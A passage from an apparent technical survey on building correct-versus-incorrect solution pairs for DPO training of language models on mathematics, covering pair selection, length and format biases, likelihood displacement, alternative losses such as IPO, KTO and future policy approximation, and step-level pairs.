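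Some rules also reuse a solution in many pairs when few are available. With 30 samples, $K=10$ and only one correct solution, that solution is the chosen one in all ten pairs. If the checker accepted it by mistake, all ten pairs are bad. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) avoids such reuse because it may cause overfitting. The method trains a model to write easier questions that lead up to a hard one, so its pairs contain questions instead of solutions. It ranks 20 candidates per problem and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and the third best with the third worst. It then drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.25. From 918 AIME problems, this produced 1,063 pairs covering 436 problems.

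More pairs per problem bring modest gains at best. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs ($K$) on GSM8K, accuracy after one round rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that repeating prompts with varied responses did not necessarily help. A likely reason is that the extra solutions are often near-copies, as they were for Yuan and colleagues. *DIVE* (2025) therefore selects for diversity when it draws several responses from the correct and incorrect pools.

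### Letting a reward model choose

A checker gives every right solution the same mark, so its marks don't distinguish a clear solution from a lucky one. A reward model can rank them. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, compared both with random pairing. They sampled eight solutions per problem from the MATH training set and ran one round of DPO. For the reward-model rules, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight, using the lowest step score as the process model's score for each solution. A further rule added rejected solutions that were wrong but that the process model had rated highly. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks.

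| How the pairs were chosen | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Random right and wrong | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model, highest and lowest | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Process reward model, highest and lowest | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Process reward model plus high-scoring wrong solutions | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of pairing rule. Every rule raised the 7B Qwen model's score by at least 5.5 points, and none raised Llama's by more than 1.1. Random pairing came within about a point of the best rule on all three models, and it doesn't require a reward model.

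Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring solutions becomes riskier as $N$ grows, because the worst of 100 solutions is likely to be gibberish, and a model learns little from being steered away from gibberish. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used reward-model scores and found that the best rejected response lay about two standard deviations below the mean. Its rule takes the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected one from only five, so that drawing more samples improves the chosen response without making the rejected one absurd. *AIR* (2025) similarly found that moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best on general preference data scored by a judge, with a chosen response that scored at least 8. Drawing the rejected solution at random from the incorrect ones mostly avoids the problem, since it picks typical errors.

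### When one list is empty

For a problem the model never solves, the developer can use a correct solution from elsewhere. Pang and colleagues added GSM8K's human-written solution to the list of correct solutions for every problem, so it was the chosen solution in every pair for an unsolved problem. *InfiAlign* (2025) paired chosen solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 with rejected ones from the trained model's own wrong attempts. Both approaches cover problems that self-sampling can't, but the chosen and rejected solutions then come from different sources and can differ in style. GSM8K's human solutions are terse and mark their calculations with double angle brackets, while DeepSeek-R1's are long and full of self-checks. DPO can lower its loss by moving the policy towards the style of the chosen solutions, whether or not the mathematics improves.

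Taking more samples keeps both the chosen and rejected solutions on-policy, but the number needed rises quickly as the pass rate $p$ falls. At $p=0.01$, it takes 69 samples to have a 50% chance of getting a pair. Even then, the solution that passes may be a false accept, as with any problem the model rarely solves.

If nearly all solutions are right, the developer can raise the sampling *temperature* $T$, which controls randomness. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a 99% probability and a wrong one 1% at $T=1$. The wrong digit then comes up 0.3% of the time at $T=0.8$ and 2.8% at $T=1.3$. Pang and colleagues raised the temperature in the later rounds on GSM8K, hoping for more wrong solutions, and Tu and colleagues also raised it as training went on. The extra errors may be slips that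 the model would rarely make at its normal temperature, in which case training against them has limited value.

Harder problems supply errors that the model actually makes. For example, Tu and colleagues drew 8,000 problems for their longer runs from the three hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. If the problems are too hard, however, the model produces no correct solutions to pair with the wrong ones.

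A second score can also make it possible to build a pair from a problem whose sampled solutions are all correct. *CoME* (2026), which trains agents to operate mobile phones, ranks such solutions by the quality of their intermediate reasoning and rejects one that reached the correct result through invalid steps. This addresses lucky answers, but the labels are only as reliable as the reasoning score.

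### What a pair can teach by accident

The DPO loss compares two whole solutions and does not indicate which difference between them made one wrong. Each update raises the probability of everything in the chosen solution relative to everything in the rejected one. Over thousands of pairs, chance differences in wording largely cancel, but recurring differences, such as right solutions being shorter, accumulate.

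The length difference is large for reasoning models, which write long deliberations before they answer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5B model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B model. This comparison is between solutions to the same problem, so it shows the difference a developer would find in actual pairs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports a similar gap on MATH, where wrong solutions averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000, but part of that gap arises because harder problems have longer solutions and more failures. A limit on output length can widen the gap, since a solution cut off before its final answer counts as wrong.

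Wrong and right solutions differ much less in length when the model doesn't write out long reasoning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took one wrong and one right solution. The wrong ones averaged 184 words and the right ones 171.

Even so, a model can learn to write short solutions rather than correct ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's shorter solutions were more often correct at the start of training. In some unstable runs, where they never updated the reference model, the policy collapsed into very short outputs and its accuracy on held-out problems fell. In stable runs with similar data, solutions gradually grew longer, so a length gap in the pairs doesn't by itself determine the outcome. *ChainPrune* (2026) examined training that always marks the shorter solution as chosen to reduce redundant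 reasoning. Reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model. A developer could limit the effect of length by pairing each correct solution with the incorrect one closest to it in length.

Format has the same effect, as in the earlier case of an answer rejected for its full stop, and it can account for a large part of an apparent gain. When Tu and colleagues prompted the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step and box its answer, it averaged 1.9% on four benchmarks. After ordinary fine-tuning on solutions in the required layout, it averaged 25.5%. They did this fine-tuning before building any pairs for Llama so that the pairs would differ less in layout.

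*Every FLOP Counts* used the effect to repair formatting. The developers built pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, and computed the loss only on the formatting. Otherwise, DPO would also have penalised the valid reasoning in the rejected solution.

### Selecting pairs by similarity, difficulty and quality

If two solutions agree up to a single error, DPO can teach the model little except that error. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2025) gives an example in which John buys four notebooks at \$3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a \$20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted total of \$10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted \$12 from \$20 and answers \$8.00 instead of \$9.20.

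To find such near misses, they scored about 600,000 solutions from a 7B model for six kinds of error, including missing steps and contradictions. They discarded the worst solutions and kept about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution was moderately wrong. They then compared these with random right–wrong pairs on three 1.5B Qwen models, using the same number of training steps and three to five random seeds per run. Training on near misses gave higher accuracy than training on random pairs, by 1.6 to 3.0 points on GSM8K and 2.4 to 3.0 points on MATH. In the results table, training on random pairs lowered MATH accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points from the starting model, although one passage describes a slight improvement for one of the three models.

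The gaps are several times the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 0.7 points. But the near-miss runs also gave some pairs more weight than others, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of selection from that of weighting. Tu and colleagues' high-scoring wrong solutions are similar near misses. Adding them to the process-model pairs improved the 7B Qwen model by 1.2 points and the other two hardly at all.

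Two methods developed on general preference data measure similarity and difficulty. *DCRM* (2025) rates a pair highly when the reward gap is large but the responses differ by few token edits and have similar probabilities under the reference model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by $\beta$ times the margin, calculated with an existing DPO-trained model and the checkpoint it started from. A small value means that the trained model barely distinguishes the two responses. With a rule-based checker, it could also mean that the label is wrong.

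In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected pairs with a large gap in reasoning quality. The chosen solutions came from a 32B model and the rejected ones from a 3B model of the same family. A language model judged every solution on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last. Nemotron-8B reached 60% on hard mathematics when trained on all 16,500 pairs, and came within 0.65 points of that when trained on the 5,000 with the largest gap in any one quality. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion. The comparison is only with the full set, so any 5,000 pairs might have been enough.

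A ranking rule that is good at finding the best solution may still build poor pairs, because it also has to pick the rejected solutions. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) trained one base model on 4,000 pairs from the same pool with the same recipe, changing only the ranking rule. The model scored 0.758 on a measure based on 16 attempts per problem when trained on pairs ranked with a hard cut-off, and 0.596 when they were ranked by a plain sum of scores. It scored only 0.571 with a differently weighted sum, which validation had picked as best for selecting a single top solution. The registered prediction was that this weighted sum would come within 0.04 of the cut-off rule. The evaluation used the same type of cut-off, which may have favoured the cut-off rule.

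Lee and colleagues also tested how much the checker's labels matter. Using solutions from Nemotron-4B to the same 3,500 problems, they trained Nemotron-8B on all four combinations of preferred and rejected solutions: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. All four, even wrong over right, improved on the starting model's mathematics average of about 71.1%. Right over wrong did best at 73.0%, and wrong over wrong did worst at 71.9%.

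They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That explanation fits the pairs with two right or two wrong solutions better than the reversed pairs, which presumably favoured worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on this kind of text, regardless of which solution is preferred. The differences are small, and the base model was already strong at mathematics, so the labels may matter more for a weaker model. Still, experiments meant to show gains from a checker should include a run with reversed or random labels. Here, a comparison with only the untrained baseline would have made the labels appear responsible for the full 1.9-point gain.

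## What the DPO loss does to correct and incorrect solutions

Training with the DPO loss widens the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected solutions in each pair, but it does not necessarily make the chosen solution more likely. On mathematics, the chosen solution often becomes less likely.

### The gradient of one pair

A pair with margin $m$ has a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

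$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ points in the direction that raises the chosen solution's log-probability fastest. The update subtracts the rejected solution's gradient from this one and multiplies the difference by the pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start of training $m=0$ and $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so every pair has weight $\beta/2$. For $\beta=0.1$, the weight and the loss change with the margin as follows.

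| Margin $m$ | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose margin is still small or negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, however, so even pairs of solutions that the policy already separates widely keep updating the model a little.

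### Only the margin counts

Suppose that, with $\beta=0.1$, training lowers the log-probability of the chosen solution by 10 and that of the rejected one by 50. The margin is then $-10+50=40$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the chosen solution is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen solution's log-probability had risen by 20 and the rejected one's had fallen by 20.

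The probabilities of all possible solutions sum to one, so any probability these two solutions lose must go to others. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that this probability moves to responses outside the training data. For a mathematics problem, those could be other correct solutions, incorrect ones or nonsense, and the loss has no term that favours one over another.

A fall in the chosen solution's probability does not necessarily lower the solve rate. The solve rate is the total probability of all correct solutions, and a single solution of 200 tokens normally accounts for almost none of it. If that solution's log-probability falls by 10 nats, spread evenly over the 200 tokens, each token's probability falls by only about 5%. Training lowers the solve rate when it also suppresses steps that other correct solutions need.

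Researchers call this fall in the probability of chosen responses *likelihood displacement*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses through four passes over the data. Of those whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. The paper proposes a modified loss, SquaredPO, in which the effective $\beta$ for a chosen response increases as its probability falls. With SquaredPO, the share that kept falling was 4.21%.

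### Shared steps and unequal gradients

If each solution had its own score, a DPO update would always make the chosen solution more likely, because it would raise that solution's score and lower the rejected one's. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result, that an update raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current model implies. A correct solution always beats an incorrect one, so it would meet this condition. In a neural network, though, the same weights produce every solution, so an update that makes one solution less likely can do the same to a similar one.

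Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small update changes the chosen solution's log-probability by an amount proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The chosen solution becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected solution's gradient is sufficiently longer. For example, if the cosine is 0.9 and the rejected gradient is 20% longer, then $0.9\times1.2=1.08$, which is more than 1, so the chosen solution becomes less likely. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$.

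Right and wrong solutions to the same problem usually share much of their text. In the problem about Beth's cookies, solution A has "8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6" where solution C has "8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5". The text before the 12 or the 10 is identical, so its contributions to the two gradients cancel exactly. Both solutions then divide by 16, but in different contexts. Training against C makes that division less likely after 80, and probably also after 96, because the same weights handle both cases. Training on A makes the division more likely, but this effect may be weaker.

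In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the direction and length of these gradients. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on pairs from MATH and from two non-mathematical datasets, Stanford IMDb and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless. In IMDb, the response is a single token that labels a film review as positive or negative, while Helpful and Harmless contains moderately long replies to users. The updates from chosen and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on the other two datasets. On MATH, the gradients of rejected solutions were also consistently longer than those of chosen ones.

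The three datasets differ in both length and subject, so the comparison can't show that mathematics itself is the cause. Any long responses that share many steps might behave the same way, and Oh and colleagues point out that correct and incorrect programs share function signatures and control flow.

Improbable tokens have larger gradients, which likely explains the difference in length. A network gives each possible token a raw score, or *logit*, before converting the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%. As training makes the rejected solution less likely, its gradient grows. The DPO weight shrinks at the same time, but it multiplies both gradients equally, so it slows the update without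 correcting the imbalance. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) uses mathematical analysis, without experiments, to reach the related conclusion that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones.

The most common explanation for likelihood displacement is the similarity between the two responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several others, including the effect of the fine-tuning that precedes DPO and the model's limited capacity.

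### Pairs that always go one way

DPO's derivation assumes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse response, and these reversals are what limit the margin. Suppose the judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $q$. Averaged over many judgements, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta m)=q$, or

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the best margin is about 14 for $q=0.8$ and about 46 for $q=0.99$. A rule-based checker always gives the same result for the same solution, so $q=1$ and no finite margin is best.

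Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO's KL penalty can fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. If one response always beats another, the implied difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, even though raising $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

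The same can happen with human judges when data are scarce. If people prefer one response 80% of the time but the dataset records a single comparison, the observed preference is 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward model is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that safeguard.

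They illustrated the problem with three possible responses, where the first had beaten the other two and the second had beaten the third. DPO drove the probability of the first response to 1 for every $\beta$ they tried. Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), stayed close to the reference model when the regularisation was strong. It replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a finite target:

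$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

For $\beta=0.1$, IPO's target margin is 5. If the margin exceeds 5, the loss rises and training reduces it. With only two possible responses, equally likely at first, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred one a probability of 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, while DPO pushes that probability toward 100% in both cases.

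The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO also has a finite solution. If the checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, that solution's factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ corresponds to a margin of $1/\beta$, or 10 for $\beta=0.1$. The margin in DPO is unlimited because the loss treats the checker's verdicts as Bradley–Terry preferences.

An unlimited margin is acceptable in principle, since an ideal solver would never write a wrong solution. But training continues to suppress the wrong solution long after the model has learned to rank the pair, which can make the shared steps less likely too. IPO limits this pressure, but its loss also depends only on the margin, so the chosen solution can still become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen solution falls by 10 and that of the rejected one by 15, the pair exactly meets an IPO target of 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues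 tested IPO only on small artificial problems and left language models to later work.

Without a finite target, DPO can be very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DPO at four learning rates. The model averaged 38.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 39.2% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and to 47.9% at $5\times10^{-6}$, the best of the four, but at $10^{-5}$ it fell to 34.6%, lower than before training.

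### Three changes to the loss

The NLL term adds a direct push towards the chosen solution, with weight $\alpha/|y_w|$, where $|y_w|$ is the solution's length in tokens. For $\alpha=1$ and 200 tokens, the weight is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial weight of 0.05. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the NLL weight stays fixed, and the two are equal at a margin of about 29. Beyond that, training increasingly resembles ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. Theory offers some support for such a term. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) cites a proof that DPO with added supervised fine-tuning can do well if the data cover the responses of one good policy, even if they don't cover every policy the model might drift towards.

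*DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the model only when the chosen solution has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Oh and colleagues used, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta m-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

In the earlier pair, the chosen solution fell by 10 and the rejected one by 50. With $\lambda=50$, the penalty lowers the expression inside $\sigma$ from 4 to $4-500=-496$ and raises the loss from 0.02 to 496. The penalty is so steep that it almost rules out any fall. This may explain why changing $\lambda$ from 5 to 500 moved Oh and colleagues' average by less than half a point.

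*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) does away with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r$ be the change in a solution's log-probability relative to the reference model and $z_0$ a baseline. With equal weights on right and wrong solutions, the loss for one solution is

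$$1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\ \text{ if right},\qquad 1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\ \text{ if wrong}$$

The loss falls as $r$ rises above the baseline for a right solution or drops below it for a wrong one. The gradient is largest near the baseline and shrinks on either side, so KTO has little further effect on a wrong solution that is already very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the KL divergence from the reference model as the baseline. This is never negative, so a right solution has to gain probability to rise above it. In the version that Oh and colleagues describe, the baseline $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the dataset, which can be negative. When it is, a right solution can lose probability and still stay above the baseline.

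KTO suits a checker well because a checker labels each solution separately. Four correct solutions to an easy problem can't form a preference pair, but KTO can train on all four. Ethayarajh and colleagues, working mainly with general preference data, found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good responses, which suggests it could work on hard problems where correct solutions are rare.

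### Weighting by the future policy

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried something simpler, an offline variant of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It performed as well as DPO on all the models they tested except the largest, a 30B Llama. Oh and colleagues start from a similar method, which they call *Off-RL*. It maximises the average of

$$R\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

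where $R$ is +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one. The power $1/|y|$ turns the probability of the whole solution into a typical probability per token (the geometric mean). In the gradient this quantity becomes the solution's weight, so a wrong solution counts for less as it becomes less likely. The brake comes late, however. By the time the wrong solution's probability has dropped, training has already suppressed the steps it shares with right ones. Under Off-RL, the log-probabilities of right and wrong solutions fell together.

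*Future policy approximation* (FPA) applies the brake earlier by estimating where training is heading. For each token, it extends the change from the reference model to the current policy:

$$\hat\pi\;\propto\;\pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how far ahead FPA estimates the policy and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of DPO-Positive. Suppose a token in a wrong solution has only one alternative, and the token's probability has fallen from 50% to 40%. With $\lambda=2$, the estimated future probability is 23%. FPA uses this lower figure for the token's contribution to the weight, so the weight shrinks before the token's actual probability falls that far. The gradient itself still comes from the current policy.

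The estimate was fairly accurate. Oh and colleagues compared a model after 5,000 updates with the same run after 20,000. The KL divergence between the two was 12.69, but it dropped to 0.67 when they extrapolated the earlier model with $\lambda=2$.

For the main comparison, they sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 MATH training problems and left out problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. They trained three models with each method and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. The table gives average accuracy (%).

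| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning on right solutions | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with NLL term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

None of the three changes to the DPO loss consistently improved on plain DPO. DPO-Positive helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but left Llama well below its starting score. The comparison didn't test KTO's main advantage, because the dataset excluded the problems that only KTO can use. FPA had the best average on all three models, ahead of DPO by 3.9, 3.8 and 1.2 points. Its lead on Qwen3-4B-Base held over three random seeds, with FPA averaging 50.9% and DPO 47.0%.

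The lead depends on $\lambda$. On Qwen3-4B-Base, only $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$ beat DPO, and $\lambda=5$ gave 47.4%. Oh and colleagues, who chose the value of $\lambda$ using held-out problems, describe the method as fairly insensitive to it because most values beat Off-RL on that model.

Further experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base support the explanation in terms of shared steps. Applying FPA's weights only to wrong solutions gave an accuracy of 47.9%, better than Off-RL. When the weights were applied only to right solutions, accuracy fell to 18.6%. The right solutions were losing probability, so the extrapolation predicted a further loss and reduced their weight further. Halving the penalty on wrong solutions didn't help (45.1%), so FPA's gain can't come just from penalising them less. Adding a KL penalty to Off-RL raised its average to 48.4%, the best result of any alternative. In a longer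 run, Off-RL's accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates, while FPA's remained fairly stable.

The gains on code were smaller. Oh and colleagues trained on problems from TACO and APPS, two collections of programming problems with tests, and evaluated on three code benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.0% before training, 40.3% after DPO, 40.8% after Off-RL and 41.6% after FPA. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 23.3%, 26.1%, 26.0% and 27.4%, respectively. Over three seeds on the Qwen model, FPA scored 1.4 points higher than DPO. Off-RL was slightly better than FPA on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. Wrong programs may interfere less with correct programs than wrong derivations do with correct derivations, but Oh and colleagues did not measure gradients on code.

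They also compared FPA with DAPO, an online method derived from GRPO that keeps sampling until each batch contains only problems with both right and wrong solutions. On two H200 GPUs, FPA brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 73% on MATH-500 in about 3 hours, 1 for sampling solutions and 2 for training. DAPO took around 17 hours to reach a similar accuracy. A developer who tries several settings saves even more time with FPA, because all the offline runs can reuse the same solutions. The comparison only measures time to a given accuracy on one small model, so it doesn't show which method would do better with more compute.

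### Conflicting results on the NLL term

Pang and colleagues called the NLL term crucial. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat on the same GSM8K pairs with and without it, and after one round the model scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO without the term gave only 60.3%. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it, most of all in the model that was fine-tuned first. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in every case.

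They also showed why fine-tuning on correct solutions alone isn't enough. It raised the log-probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because the two share so much text. The combined loss raised the log-probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues added the same term to online and semi-online DPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the chosen solutions' log-probability not falling much without it. That is plausible because these methods keep drawing fresh solutions instead of training repeatedly on the same pairs. They also warn that dividing the term by length gives shorter solutions a stronger boost, which could encourage the collapse into very short outputs that they saw in some runs.

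Oh and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Pang and colleagues, since both trained offline. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the NLL term lowered the average from 47.9% to 45.3%, and all four values of $\alpha$ tried, from 0.25 to 2, gave a lower average than plain DPO. The term made almost no difference on the other two models. On GSM8K alone, the Qwen3 model scored 88.6% with the term at $\alpha=1$ and 85.1% without it. This is weak support for the earlier result, because it was a single run and the other three values of $\alpha$ gave about 82%.

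One possible explanation is that the models differed in how much they could gain from imitating correct solutions, which is all the NLL term trains them to do. Fine-tuning Llama-2-70B-chat on its own correct solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 65.2%, more than DPO did. The same kind of fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 2 points, while DPO raised it by 9. If so, adding the NLL term would help Llama-2-70B-chat more.

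The data and the tuning differed too. Pang and colleagues included human-written solutions among the chosen ones, whereas Oh and colleagues used only the model's own and tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ for plain DPO. If DPO is as sensitive to these settings on other models as it was on Qwen3-4B-Base, a poorly tuned run without the NLL term could make the term look more valuable than it is. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A developer can at least compare accuracy on held-out problems with and without the term, and log the chosen solutions' log-probability during training. If the log-probability isn't falling without the term, there is little drop for the term to prevent.

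## Pairs that mark where a solution goes wrong

DPO on whole solutions penalises the correct steps of a wrong solution along with the faulty one. If a developer pairs C, a wrong solution to the cookie problem, with B, which starts "two dozen is 24", training lowers the probability of C's correct first step, "4 × 2 = 8 dozen".

Solutions with right answers have the opposite problem, since they can contain bad steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) give an example in which Betty has half the price of a \$100 wallet and receives \$15 from her parents and \$30 from her grandparents. A model correctly answers that she needs \$5 more, but first claims that she needs 100 × 2 = \$200 in total. An answer checker passes this solution, so training on it also makes the pointless \$200 step more likely.

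### Scoring a partial solution

An answer checker can't grade a half-finished solution, so the developer keeps the first few steps, has the policy write many continuations from there, and checks their final answers. The share of correct answers, or *continuation rate*, estimates the policy's chance of success from that point. If the developer keeps no steps, the continuation rate is the solve rate.

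Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, use a problem that asks for the smallest positive integer $x$ for which $x+4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. In a wrong solution, the first three steps are sound, but the fourth adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The final answer is then 6 instead of 3. Suppose the policy writes 20 continuations from each point, with these invented results:

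| Last step kept | Right answers out of 20 | Continuation rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.80 | |
| 1. $x+4609\equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$ | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2. $x\equiv 2104-4609 \pmod{12}$ | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3. 2104 − 4609 = −2505 | 15 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 4. −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| 5. $x\equiv 30 \pmod{12}$ | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The rate drops sharply at step 4 but stays above zero because the policy sometimes recalculates and corrects the error. The last column shows each step's *advantage*, an idea that PPO applies to tokens and GRPO to whole solutions.

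To build a pair, the developer keeps steps 1 to 3 as a shared beginning. The rejected side goes on with the faulty step 4, and the chosen side with one of the 15 continuations from step 3 that reached the right answer. Write $s$ for the shared steps and $y'_w$ and $y'_l$ for what follows them. The log-probability of $s$ is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves the margin

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_w\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_l\mid x,s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_l\mid x,s)}$$

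The loss therefore puts no direct pressure on the three sound steps.

With 20 continuations, the standard error of a rate can be as high as 0.11, so the dip from 0.80 to 0.75 is within sampling error, but the fall to 0.10 is far too large to be. Scoring five steps of one wrong solution takes 100 continuations. If the rate stays low once it has fallen, a binary search can find the fall with fewer.

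A continuation rate measures whether this policy can still succeed, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A correct step will lower the rate if it leads to a calculation the policy can't do, and a mistake the policy usually ignores may hardly affect it. The method worked in Betty's case, where Setlur and colleagues found that the \$200 step had a low advantage.

### What the eight-fold figure means

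Setlur and colleagues tested this approach on GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modelled on the two collections and solved them. The researchers fine-tuned two 7B models, DeepSeekMath and Llama 2, on the solutions and compared ways to improve the models further using the same problems.

For DPO, they drew eight wrong solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and used the *Self-Explore* procedure to look for the first bad step in each. They sampled five continuations from every step and counted the step as recoverable if any of them reached the right answer. They then cut the wrong solution off after the first step with the lowest score and paired what remained with a complete right solution.

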